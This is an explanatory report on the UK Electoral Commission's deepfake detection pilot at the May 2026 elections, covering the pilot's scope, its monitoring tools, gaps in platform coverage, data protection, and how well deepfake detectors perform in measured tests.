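# The UK Electoral Commission's deepfake detection pilot at the May 2026 elections

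## The pilot, its organisers and the elections it covered

In spring 2026 the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance in the UK, piloted a system for detecting deepfakes on social media. Deepfakes are synthetic or altered audio, video or images that make a person appear to say or do something they did not. The Commission worked with the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office innovation unit, to look for deepfakes that might mislead voters or misrepresent candidates in the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. That October, the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said that software had gone through about three million posts and passed 147 items to human analysts, who found ten misleading enough to refer to social media companies or the police (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System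 to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

### What a deepfake is, and how easy one had become to make

The word "deepfake" covers several techniques. A voice-cloning program uses recordings of a politician to produce speech in that voice from any script. Other software alters real footage so that the lips fit new words or one face replaces another, and image and video generators can make a whole scene from a written description. People also combine these techniques. In January 2026 the MP Emily Darlington told a Commons committee about 73 TikTok accounts that laid AI-generated audio over real news footage, making the prime minister, Keir Starmer, seem to announce policies that neither the government nor any party had. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, the accounts had posted over 6,000 videos since the previous May, 197 of them in a single week of December.

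Some AI-made campaign material falls outside the definition of a deepfake. Rangarajan told another group of MPs on 21 April, according to the UK Parliament's transcript, that there appeared to be an AI-generated candidate in Scotland. An invented candidate is not a deepfake because it does not depict a real person, although it might mislead voters just as much.

Rangarajan said in January that the barrier to making deepfakes had fallen "so precipitously that anyone can make them". Tests in the United States support at least part of this claim. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, whose researchers tried popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots would still make fake election images. Most of them also failed to recognise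 AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. The finding about making fakes concerns still images, and a convincing video of a named candidate is harder to make, but making the images took only an ordinary chatbot and a typed request.

### What the Commission regulates, and what it leaves alone

The Commission's ordinary work is largely about money. Its staff enforce the rules on political donations and campaign spending, publish parties' accounts, advise candidates on the law and recommend changes to it. The Commission dates from 2000 and answers to three parliaments, in London, Cardiff and Edinburgh, according to the background notes to its *Post poll statement* (2026). Local returning officers and their teams, not the Commission, run the polls.

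The Commission also does not judge whether campaigners are telling the truth. "No one regulates campaign material itself," Rangarajan told the MPs in January. When the committee's chair asked whose job it was to deal with videos like the Starmer ones, Rangarajan did not think it was anyone's, and attributed this partly to a long tradition of free political speech that includes a right to be wrong. The Commission can, however, publicly contradict false claims about the electoral process, such as a clip saying that a candidate has withdrawn or that the vote is off, because it knows the true answer.

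The pilot's scope went somewhat beyond the running of the election. In its launch announcement, the Electoral Commission gave two examples of what it was looking for: a false video of a candidate withdrawing, and a false audio clip of a candidate making offensive remarks. The first is about the running of the election, but the second is about a candidate's reputation during a contest, where a regulator has to be much more careful about seeming to take sides.

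The Commission had no takedown power, meaning a legal power to require a platform to remove a post. If it found such a clip, it could make a removal request, which the platform was free to refuse.

### What ACE contributed

ACE is part of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and in the pilot it mainly helped the Commission choose and buy technology. The Home Office had already assessed the many detection tools on offer in what Rangarajan called a deepfake challenge. He told MPs in January that some tools worked and some did not, and that some did better on video and others on audio or text. The Commission repeated and extended part of that assessment to choose its own tools. It then worked with ACE to contract several private companies, which Rangarajan did not name, to run the technology. The system was operating around the clock by 21 April. The Commission paid for it from its existing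 budget, which Rangarajan said was possible because of the Home Office's help.

### Why the Commission took this on

Rangarajan said in the launch announcement that a deepfake was "yet to meaningfully affect a UK election" and that the Commission meant to keep it that way. Around a quarter of the voters the Commission surveyed about the 2024 general election nevertheless reported seeing or hearing a deepfake. Rangarajan told MPs in April that disinformation had been "the dog that has not barked" at recent UK elections, meaning that the Commission had seen no sign of a significant effect on an outcome. The Commission did not yet have its own deepfake scanner at those elections, so it could speak only of what it had learned by other means.

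Much of the urgency came from elections in other countries. The Commission cited Ireland, where a fake video showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing days before the 2025 vote, and Rangarajan spoke of a "scary level" of information manipulation in Hungary. In Britain, a fake had shown the MP George Freeman defecting to another party. Polling for the Commission found that around 70% of people were worried about deepfakes. Rangarajan was most concerned that voters would stop believing what they saw and heard in a campaign, which could happen even if no fake changed a result.

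The pilot also had a legislative motive. A Representation of the People Bill was before Parliament, and an MP asked Rangarajan whether the government had missed a chance to deal with deepfakes in it. He answered that the Commission itself had not been able to come up with the right provision, and might have more to propose once it had learned from the pilot what was happening. In *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026), an interview published the day after the launch was reported, Rangarajan also presented the pilot as a way to build expertise for later elections. The pilot was therefore partly a research project, and the Commission would still have learned something from a campaign with few deepfakes, provided that the software could detect any that appeared.

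The pilot's funding and mandate came from the Commission's corporate plan, which Parliament approved in 2025. The plan added foreign information threats to the Commission's work. Rangarajan expected about 100 more staff, but he also planned to use them for several other jobs, including a large education project.

### The elections of 7 May

Rangarajan called the May 2026 elections the biggest set of elections since the 2024 general election. More than 25,000 candidates stood, and voting took place at more than 17,000 polling places.

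English voters chose local councillors. Scotland elected its parliament under the Additional Member System, in which each voter has one ballot paper for a constituency candidate and another for a regional party or independent. Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, under a system new to Wales. Sixteen new constituencies each returned six members, which raised the size of the chamber from 60 to 96. Each voter had a single vote for a closed party list or an independent, so a damaging fake of one candidate could reduce the vote for that party's whole list. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could vote in Scotland and Wales but not in England.

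Mansfield (2026), in *May 7, 2026*, reported that more than two-thirds of the members elected to the Senedd had never sat there before, and that Plaid Cymru and Reform UK won 77 of the 96 seats between them. Anyone checking recordings would therefore be dealing with many politicians whose faces and voices few viewers know well.

### From the January plan to the June finish

The Guardian made the plan public on 8 January 2026, in a report summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The stated focus was then Scotland and Wales, and the Commission was also asking the government for takedown powers. Five days later Rangarajan told MPs that he had just done the contracting and hoped to run the detectors (software that estimates whether AI made or altered a recording or image) "from March to about June".

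The start slipped to the middle of April. The best date for the launch is Thursday 16 April, when Eichler (2026) reported it in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*. Scanning may have begun slightly earlier, because the Commission's announcement described the system as already live. Rangarajan told MPs on Tuesday 21 April that it had started "last week", which, if he meant that literally, puts the first scans no earlier than Monday 13 April. The Commission had about three weeks of monitoring before polling day, compared with at least five under the January plan.

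This phase of the pilot covered England, Scotland and Wales, which were voting on 7 May, but not Northern Ireland. The Commission said only that it would consider how the work might apply to future elections across the UK. Monitoring was to continue until mid-June to allow time for evaluation.

### Which findings have appeared

At the launch, the Commission promised to share its findings after the elections. On 21 April, Rangarajan promised MPs "a full evaluation and report" and said he would be happy to come back and discuss it.

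On polling day, Rangarajan stated that the Commission had "not seen significant deepfakes affecting these elections". The Electoral Commission made the same statement about the Scottish contest. Both statements were made with more than a month of the pilot still to run, and neither included a definition of "significant". The Commission said it would publish its analysis of the elections in the autumn. Cooke (2026) reported in the Independent at the end of May that findings from the pilot itself were at least six months away.

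Results have since come out piecemeal. The Commission released its research on the Senedd election on 14 September (Price, 2026, *Record turnout at Senedd election but concerns grow over abuse and misinformation*). *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026) reports that, in this research, 12% of people had seen deepfake material. Survey figures for England were out by 20 September, when *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (Monaghan, 2026) put the share there at one in ten. These figures record what people believed they had seen, not what the software found. Rangarajan gave the pilot's own headline counts in early October, at a panel discussion during the Conservative Party conference.

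The separate report that Rangarajan promised MPs does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. For now, the Commission's account of its system is scattered across press statements, parliamentary evidence and remarks at a party conference.

### The Commission's other uses of AI

The deepfake work was one of four AI projects at the Commission. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* of the United Kingdom describes all four. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, wrote the profile as part of a series on election authorities. The profile relies mainly on interviews with the Commission's own AI experts, so it is a better guide to what the Commission intended than to how well the projects worked.

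The Commission is developing a tool to process the receipts and invoices that parties and candidates submit after a general election, which can number more than 10,000. The tool is meant to extract the figures, check them against the rules and prepare them for the Commission's public database. Another project searches online news for stories about political finance and drafts an internal digest, which staff then correct. The Commission was also planning to give all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant for everyday tasks.

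The Commission planned three tools for the deepfake project. The first was a detector that would examine the material. The second would scan social media platforms for recurring narratives and for signs that groups of accounts were coordinating to push the same material. The third, which the Commission calls an "evidence locker", would store flagged items and the data attached to them. Staff could use it when working with the police and when writing the reports that the Commission must by law produce after elections.

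Rangarajan chairs an AI Working Group that includes the heads of the Commission's directorates. The group considers proposals from individual teams and decides which should go to the Portfolio Assurance Board for formal approval. In early 2026 the Commission was still finishing its internal policy on AI, including rules on who may use which data. International IDEA classes all four projects as ways of streamlining internal operations. That description suits the work on invoices and news digests but fits the deepfake project poorly, because the deepfake software examines what members of the public post, and a mistake can lead the Commission to ask a company to delete somebody's lawful speech.

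### The five steps of the work

The Commission's descriptions of the pilot amount to a sequence of five steps.

1. Scope and collection: the Commission decides which people, subjects and platforms to watch, and the monitoring software gathers posts that match.
2. Testing: detectors examine the audio, video or image and give each item a confidence score, a number for how likely it is to be synthetic.
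3. Human review: the software passes suspicious items, or flags, to an analyst, who looks at every potential deepfake before the Commission takes any action.
4. Response: the Commission can alert the candidate or party, correct a false claim about the election in public, or send the platform a removal request. Rangarajan's aim for a future system is to warn those affected within three hours of a clip's first appearance, which he gave as roughly the time a clip takes to go viral.
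5. Referral: where an item may be unlawful, the Commission passes it to the police or another body that can act on it. An investigation can take months or years, so the Commission does not wait to learn who made a clip before responding to it.

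## Deciding what to look for and where to look

In its launch announcement, the Electoral Commission said the pilot would look for audio and video deepfakes that are meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or that falsely depict candidates. Analysts have to check the two kinds in different ways.

### The two targets

Falsehoods about the voting process are easier to target because an election authority can check them against its own records. The Commission's usual example is the fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election. According to the UK Parliament's January transcript, Rangarajan told MPs that the video imitated a broadcast by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announced that her opponent had therefore won and discouraged people from voting. He also gave an example that needs no deepfake, a post telling people that they did not need voter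 ID. Before the 2024 general election, he recalled, he asked platforms to remove false material, including some that said the election had already happened and named the winner.

The Commission's example of a false depiction of a candidate is an audio clip of offensive remarks, and it has no record against which to check such a clip. It can ask the candidate, who would have an obvious reason to deny a genuine recording, or rely on a detector, which gives only an estimate. This second target also includes abuse as well as deception. The committee's chair asked about sexualised fakes like those of Maia Sandu, Moldova's president, which might not count as political. Rangarajan said that the Commission would scan for those too and ask companies to take them down. In some circumstances, it would also tell parties and other candidates not to spread them.

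By October Rangarajan was putting more weight on the voting process. Ball reported him as saying that the Commission should focus on statements that could undermine the administration of the election. He still wanted to warn candidates about fakes of them, but he seemed to consider this a lower priority.

### What the Commission left out

Rangarajan said on the same occasion that the Commission should not arbitrate between candidates' rival campaign claims. This excludes much of what voters complain about. In a survey on the 2024 general election, 61% of respondents said they had seen misleading information about parties' policies, and 52% about candidates, according to written evidence that the Electoral Commission gave to MPs. The survey did not ask only about deepfakes, and much of what people had in mind was probably ordinary political exaggeration, which the pilot would not have addressed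 even if it had found every deepfake.

The Commission also chose to disregard who had made an item, an approach Rangarajan called "actor-agnostic". Investigating an item's origin takes time, and he told MPs in January that the Commission could not trace a clip back through long chains of automated accounts. He added that foreign and domestic activity are often hard to separate, for instance when a foreign source prompts people in Britain to make the material.

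The word "provenance" is confusing here because people who work on deepfakes also use it for information about how a file was made. The Commission wanted to know whether AI had produced a recording, but it was willing to act without knowing whose AI it was.

This neutrality fits poorly with the launch announcement, in which the Commission spoke of material "intended" to mislead. An analyst who does not know who made a clip can only guess at what they intended. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the communications regulator Ofcom, also pointed out that a deliberate lie becomes an honest mistake when someone who believes it passes it on. Rangarajan told MPs in April that if an item "is wrong", the Commission would try to get it taken down, contradict it or correct it, according to the UK Parliament's transcript. That test is easier to apply because it depends only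 on the content, but it cannot be the whole rule, since plenty of wrong statements are ordinary campaigning.

### How the scope applies to hard cases

In January the Commission was still developing its rules for responding to fakes. Ball wrote in October that staff would notify people about items "meeting its thresholds", but did not say what the thresholds were. The likely treatment of several kinds of material therefore has to be inferred.

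A comedian might post an AI video of a party leader singing, with a caption saying that it is AI-generated. Rangarajan has spoken of the need to balance the law against satire and humour, though he was discussing criminal offences, not the pilot. The video is presumably out of scope, because the caption tells viewers what they are watching. But anyone can download it and repost it without the caption, and that copy may fool people. A detector that examines only the recording would give both copies much the same score, so the analyst has to look at the post each one appears in.

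A party's own AI advert could fall inside or outside the pilot's scope. If it shows an invented crowd or an imaginary street, it depicts no real candidate and counts as campaign material, which the Commission has said it does not regulate. If it makes an opponent appear to say something they never said, it falsely depicts a candidate, and the Commission has no reason to exempt a party because it ignores who made an item. The second answer is an inference, but the Commission's dealings with the parties support it. Rangarajan told MPs in April that the Commission had condensed the parties' codes of conduct into a set of campaigning principles. These included not using material designed to mislead voters, and the Commission wanted independent candidates to have them too. A harder example would be a candidate who approves a cloned version of their own voice in a language they do not speak. This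 fits the definition of a deepfake, since the candidate never said those words, but it misleads nobody about the candidate's views, so an analyst would probably let it pass.

A real clip that someone has cut misleadingly can do as much damage as a deepfake. For example, an editor could remove the first half of "I would never say that all migrants are criminals" without using AI. The pilot's software was designed to detect deepfakes, and an ordinary cut contains no AI-generated material to detect. The pilot would therefore presumably miss such a clip if it concerned a candidate's opinions. If the clip misled people about the voting process, the Commission has said that it would correct the falsehood, but it would first have to learn of the clip in some other way.

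The Commission seems to have looked for still images as well as the audio and video mentioned in its announcement. On 21 April Rangarajan told MPs that Storm-1516, a pro-Russian network of automated accounts, was circulating an AI-generated image of Nigel Farage with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. "We can now detect it," he said. Being neutral about perpetrators did not stop him from naming the network behind the image.

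Some images mislead without depicting anybody. Before the Gorton and Denton by-election in early 2026, researchers found posts with AI-generated images claiming that the Green candidate, Hannah Spencer, lived in a "massive house", according to PoliticsHome, a political news site. If the images showed only a house, they were synthetic but were not deepfakes of Spencer, and the false claim about her was in the text. The same researchers found fake quotations attributed to the Reform UK candidate, Matthew Goodwin. A search for audio and video would miss a written quotation, even though it can attribute to a candidate words they never said, just as a cloned voice can. A scheme that starts from the possible harm, such as the classification in *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, depends less on the technique.

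The Farage image also raises the question of whether the pilot covered politicians who were not standing. Farage leads Reform UK and sits in the House of Commons, which was not up for election. If "candidates" is read literally, fakes of him, the prime minister or the mayor of London were out of scope. Yet Eichler mentioned deepfakes of the prime minister and the mayor when describing why the Commission had launched the pilot. Most voters also recognise these politicians, and a fake of a party leader could reduce the party's vote anywhere in the country.

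Rangarajan came closest to answering this in January, when the committee's chair asked about the fake Starmer videos. He said that if one spread widely during an election period, the Commission would try to establish whether it was fake and then decide whether to alert the platform, the politician or the media. The Commission's position is weaker between elections. Emily Darlington, the MP who raised the Starmer videos, told PoliticsHome that politicians were in a "weird grey area" because the Commission had no real remit online and the Online Safety Act did not cover elections. Rangarajan told MPs that extending the Commission's remit over campaigning between elections would require a change in the law.

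### The three planned tools

The social media monitoring tool would probably run before the detector and the evidence locker, because a detector needs something to examine. International IDEA's profile of the Commission, which Arizona State University hosts, describes the detector as "looking at the accuracy of the material". That phrase could mislead a buyer, because a detector tests whether a recording is synthetic, not whether its content is true. An AI voice can read out the correct polling hours, and someone can repost an authentic old news clip as today's, so a person still has to compare the claim with the facts.

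The monitoring tool was meant to find recurring narratives and coordinated accounts, and to study how narratives affect public sentiment. A narrative is a claim that appears in many posts with different wording. Software can find one by grouping posts with similar meanings and watching whether a group grows unusually fast. To find coordination, it might look for accounts that repeatedly post the same file within minutes of each other, or that opened on the same day and follow one another. No single sign is enough, since party volunteers often share the same graphic at the same time because a campaign office asked them to.

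Looking at accounts together can reveal patterns that individual posts don't. The 73 TikTok accounts that Darlington described had names such as "BBB UK News" and "Daily Britain News". The resemblance among dozens of accounts suggests an organised operation, though any one of their videos might look like the work of a small amateur news channel. The Scottish Parliament had already tried something similar with online abuse of its members. Rangarajan explained in January that when each member's office deletes abuse separately, nobody notices that the same people posted much of it. John Pullinger, the Commission's chair, said in March that the Commission was trying to use some of the Scottish work in its deepfake detection, according to the Speaker's Committee on the Electoral Commission's *Local Government Boundary Commission for England and Electoral Commission* (2026).

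It is unclear how much of this tool was running by the election. The Commission had a reason to want it, because it had told MPs in written evidence about reports that coordinated groups on X spread deepfake videos of politicians during the 2024 campaign. But in January Rangarajan said that the Commission could not monitor large networks of automated accounts and expected to rely mainly on the security agencies for that. His answer does not rule out a modest version of the tool, because software can detect that accounts are acting together without identifying who runs them. At the launch, the Commission promised to track the impact of deepfakes but did not mention coordination.

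The evidence locker would give the Commission its own copies of flagged items, which it needs because posts disappear. Edward Morello, another MP on the committee, described visiting Romania's election authority, where officials said that by the time they asked for a post to be removed, it had often gone and then reappeared on another page under another name. A useful record would contain the original file rather than a screen recording, because copying can destroy the traces that detectors rely on. It would also include the metadata (details such as the account, the time of posting and the link), the detector's version and confidence score, and the analyst's decision. These details would be needed to work out later why the Commission had acted.

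Researchers could use a locker that holds only flagged items to calculate precision, the share of flags that were what the Commission was looking for. But they could not estimate recall, the share of all relevant deepfakes that the system found, because the locker would not contain the ones it missed. To estimate recall, the Commission would also have to keep a random sample of the posts that the software did not flag and have people check them.

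### Collecting the posts

More than 25,000 candidates were standing, so Rangarajan's figure of about three million posts averages only about 120 per candidate over the whole pilot, or two a day. A few well-known politicians must have accounted for many of the posts, and some council candidates may have had none.

The Commission has not explained how it chose the three million. The obvious method is keyword search, which is well suited to finding content about the voting process. A few dozen phrases about postponed elections, closed polling stations, postal votes and ID would work for every area, although Wales would also need Welsh versions.

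Searching for candidates is much harder. The list of names isn't final until nominations close, a few weeks before polling day. Many candidates share a name with thousands of other people, so the search needs a second term, such as the party or the ward, and each extra term excludes some relevant posts. A fake may also have a caption that doesn't name the candidate, such as "you won't believe what she said", and the name may be spoken in the audio or not appear at all. Software can transcribe speech and search the transcript, but the searchers must then collect the video before they know whether it is relevant. Face recognition would need reference photographs of thousands of little-known people and would raise privacy problems.

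The detector can only catch deepfakes that the search has collected. If the search collects 60% of the deepfakes in circulation and the detector catches 80% of those, the system finds 48% of the total. Even a perfect detector would raise that only to 60%. A buyer who compares only the accuracy of detectors may therefore overlook the larger source of missed deepfakes.

Full Fact started from the candidates' own accounts. It told MPs in written evidence that its tools alerted its fact-checkers whenever a candidate repeated a claim they had already debunked. It also checked images that candidates shared for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI models. For the May campaign, it added TikTok and YouTube Shorts to the sources it monitored. This method avoids the problem of common names, because each account belongs to a known person. But it would miss an anonymous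 account attacking a candidate, the case that most concerned the Commission. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts*, Full Fact's review of the campaign, singles out the scale of the challenge as a lesson.

Reports from the public and the parties are a third source. Rangarajan said that parties often tell the Commission when something is going on. Morello said that Romania's authority relied entirely on reports and took about 24 hours to deal with each one. That is far too slow for a three-hour warning, but reports can come from places that no search can reach.

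### Which platforms the pilot could see

The Commission named no platforms in its launch announcement. The nearest thing to a list is from January, when Rangarajan said that monitoring is easier on open services and gave X, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta's platforms, including Instagram, as examples. He was speaking generally about what the Commission could see, three months before the pilot began, so the pilot may not have covered all of them. He did not mention YouTube. In April the MP Andrew Cooper told him that anyone who spent a little time on YouTube would find deepfakes of the prime minister at any hour.

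Rangarajan said that WhatsApp and closed Facebook groups were "very hard" to monitor, and he thought they were probably where misinformation went unseen. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so even the company cannot search them. Only members can see the posts in a closed Facebook group. This is a serious gap for a council election, because a lot of local argument takes place in residents' groups. A clip that circulated only there could reach much of a ward without appearing among the three million posts.

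One reason to keep the list of platforms secret is that anyone who knew the Commission was not watching a service could post there. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told MPs in January that the government was assessing deepfake detection technology but similarly withheld operational details, on national security grounds, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). But secrecy makes the pilot's results harder to interpret. If the pilot did not cover YouTube, for example, readers can conclude nothing about YouTube from the ten misleading items it found.

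Researchers in Ireland were more open. For the 2025 presidential election, EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that studies disinformation, named the companies it could send suspect posts to: Microsoft for LinkedIn, Meta for Facebook and Instagram, Google for YouTube, and TikTok. The list did not include X. The researchers also used a different test, looking for posts that seemed to break a platform's own terms.

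Even on an open platform, posts are much easier to read than to collect in bulk. Companies usually supply bulk data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another, and they decide who may use it and what to charge. X ended free access to its API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts. Its replacement is for academic and non-profit researchers, so it may not help a regulator that hires private companies. The pilot's contractors may have had their own agreements with platforms, but when Rangarajan told MPs that the Commission had found the money within its budget, he did not separate the cost of data from the cost of software.

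The law may eventually make it easier for researchers to get platform data. In September 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan committed the government to a framework for such access, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter, dated 15 September 2025, from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State* (2025). The framework might help outsiders check the Commission's findings, but it would not necessarily give the Commission itself any right to the data.

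### Data protection

A post about an election is personal data about its author and often reveals their political opinions. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) gives political opinions extra protection. A public body needs a lawful basis for handling them, such as a task in the public interest, and must also meet a further condition. An open post by an adult using their own name can meet the condition that the person has clearly made the information public themselves. A candidate shown in a deepfake did not publish it, so the Commission would need another condition for the candidate's data, such as a substantial public interest recognised in law.

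An organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the regulation lists the large-scale handling of political opinions as an example. It must normally tell people when it has obtained their data from another source. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, as it would with the people who wrote three million posts, it can publish a notice instead.

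No privacy notice or freedom of information reply about the pilot appears to be public. The Electoral Commission's general *Privacy policy*, as archived in February 2026, gives the Commission's public tasks under electoral law as its main legal basis for processing data, and allows contractors to process data on its behalf under written contracts. The policy gives examples of the information collected, such as helpline calls and records of website visits, but does not mention collecting social media posts. The Commission may have updated the policy when the pilot began in April.

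In that version, the Commission says that it makes no automated decisions about people. The pilot can satisfy this as long as an analyst actually reviews each flag. The Commission also says that it does no profiling, which it describes as processing that "analyses or aims to predict behaviour". A tool that looks for coordinated accounts has to analyse how accounts behave. If the Commission used such a tool on accounts belonging to identifiable people, it would have needed to revise the profiling statement or explain why it did not apply.

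According to International IDEA, the Commission also follows three principles when it uses AI: have a clear purpose for the data, keep it no longer than appropriate and collect as little as possible. The pilot makes all three harder to follow. The evidence locker is used for both police referrals and research, which may justify keeping data for different lengths of time. The software flagged only about one post in every 20,000, so nearly all of the material came from people the Commission had no reason to look into. Deleting it quickly would protect their privacy but destroy the evidence needed to estimate recall. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample without account names and delete it once the evaluation is finished.

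## Testing whether a clip is synthetic

After the monitoring software collects a post, the Commission has to find out whether the recording is real. It can run the file through a detector, look for provenance data (information attached to a file that shows which tool made it), or check the recording against the original footage and with the person shown. The pilot had to begin with detectors because no team could watch three million posts in a few weeks.

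### From a file to a confidence score

Most detectors are classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Designs differ, but a typical detector would process a video of a candidate speaking roughly like this:

1. Preparation: the software separates the picture from the sound. It takes a few frames from each second of video, finds the face in each one, crops it and resizes it to a standard size. It cuts the sound into short segments, because many voice detectors accept only a few seconds at a time.
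2. Feature extraction: a neural network turns each face or sound segment into a list of numbers, called features. Some features may reflect the texture of skin or how a voice's energy is spread between high and low pitches, but most have no meaning that a person could name. Some networks also compare successive frames, or compare the movement of the lips with the sound.
3. Classification: the software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1, often with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives 0.95. The weights come from training, in which developers run many labelled recordings through the network and adjust it until fakes tend to score near 1 and real recordings near 0.
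4. Combination: the software merges the scores for all the frames and segments, and then the scores for picture and sound.
5. Decision: if the final score is above a chosen threshold, the software flags the item.

Preparation can fail before the detector produces a score. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on suspicious media that people had found online, reported that some detectors could not process files that were too long or showed a face in too few frames. The researchers left those files out of the detector's results. A monitoring system can't leave them out, because a file without a score may still be a deepfake. It needs a rule that sends such files to another detector or to a person.

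The method of combining scores matters a lot for political clips. In the fake Starmer videos, for example, only the sound was synthetic. A good detector might give the picture 0.05 and the sound 0.95, which average to an unhelpful 0.5. Taking the highest score would catch the video, but it also produces more false positives. If a voice detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine four-second segments, and its errors are independent, it has a 14% chance of flagging at least one of the 15 segments in a genuine one-minute speech.

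Developers can also run several detectors and take a weighted average of their outputs. *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis* (2026) describes a system that combines five voice detectors in this way. It scored 0.68 on a collection of celebrity deepfakes from the internet, even though the researchers had tuned the weights and threshold on other clips from the same collection. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Picking the best of the five detectors for each clip would have raised it to 0.95, so one of them was usually right, but users wouldn't know in advance which one.

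A confidence score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the clip is fake only if the developer has checked that about 95% of clips with that score are fake, and only for a similar mix of real and fake material. During the 2026 Iran war, X users shared a result from Hive, a commercial detector, that gave a 96.9% probability that AI had generated a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. People cited the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead. The video was genuine, according to *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and caused the false result.

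### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines which errors the system makes. Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 clips, of which 100 are synthetic and 9,900 are real. With invented but plausible numbers, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Real clips flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 90% |
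| 0.80 | 75 | 25 | 99 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 50% |

Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 removes 485 false positives but adds 40 false negatives. The right threshold depends on what happens after a clip is flagged. If software deleted posts automatically, 495 wrongly flagged clips would be intolerable. If an analyst checks every flag, as in the pilot, false positives mainly take up the analyst's time, so a lower threshold makes more sense as long as there are enough analysts.

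Precision also depends on how rare fakes are. If only 10 of the 10,000 clips were synthetic, a detector with a threshold of 0.80 would catch seven or eight of them and still flag about 100 real clips, so precision would fall from 43% to about 7%. A supplier's precision figure from a test in which half the clips were fake therefore does not show how precise the detector would be on a social media feed. The share of fakes the detector catches and the share of real clips it wrongly flags are more useful, because a buyer can apply both to their own estimate of how common fakes are.

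### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with measures that do not depend on one threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real items wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

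Many detectors look nearly perfect on the standard academic tests. Chandra and colleagues tested whether those results held for material people actually encounter. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, mostly items that users had submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, or flagged on social media. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. They ran well-known open-source detectors and 22 commercial ones on it.

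| Material | Best open-source AUC | Best commercial AUC | Commercial accuracy | Commercial recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% | 71% |

The open-source detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on their original tests. One of them, the voice detector AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The commercial detectors did much better, but their audio score is probably too high because the test labels partly depended on their own results. When the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

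The best commercial image detector had a precision of 99%, but its precision would be lower on an ordinary feed, where fakes are rarer. The paper's figures imply that about 63% of the test images were fake and that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real ones. If only one image in a hundred were fake, precision would be between a third and a half.

TrueMedia.org's users mostly submitted items that they could not judge themselves, so the test was harder than a random sample of posts would have been. The results are also becoming dated, because the researchers tested the commercial products as they stood in December 2024, and both detectors and generators have changed since then. Retraining the open-source detectors on 60% of the new collection helped a lot, and the best voice detector reached 86% accuracy on the rest, close to the commercial result. The researchers suggested that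 the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data. If so, a buyer should ask a supplier how often it adds new fakes to its training data, as well as how its network works.

Political clips are no easier to classify. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real items alleged to be fake. All had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, and fact-checkers or news organisations had verified each one. The best detector from a university or government body had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Paid detectors generally did better, but most detectors were markedly worse on video than on images. The collection is small, mostly American and weighted towards famous politicians, so the results are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a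 clip of an unknown council candidate.

It does contain the kind of low-quality copies a monitoring system has to work with. Platforms shrink and compress what users upload, which removes some of the fine detail detectors rely on and adds distortions. Most of the videos were below 720p, a modest resolution by current standards, and about three-quarters were shorter than a minute. Lin and colleagues found that simple processing of a file could mislead detectors, especially on video. They also reported that carefully adjusting the threshold improved accuracy but took more expertise than an ordinary user has.

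Cloned voices may be the hardest case for an election authority, because there is no picture to examine and a short sample of speech is enough to clone a voice. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) built a test from recordings of 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, with 2,000 genuine recordings and 36,000 fakes. Some fakes were fully synthetic, and others had only some of the words replaced. One detector, AASIST, flagged 91% of the fakes but also 90% of the genuine recordings. A much larger detector, trained on fakes in many languages, wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine recordings and missed about 25% of the fakes. On a standard laboratory test, both detectors have an equal error rate of around 1%, measured at the setting where they wrongly flag genuine recordings as often as they miss fakes.

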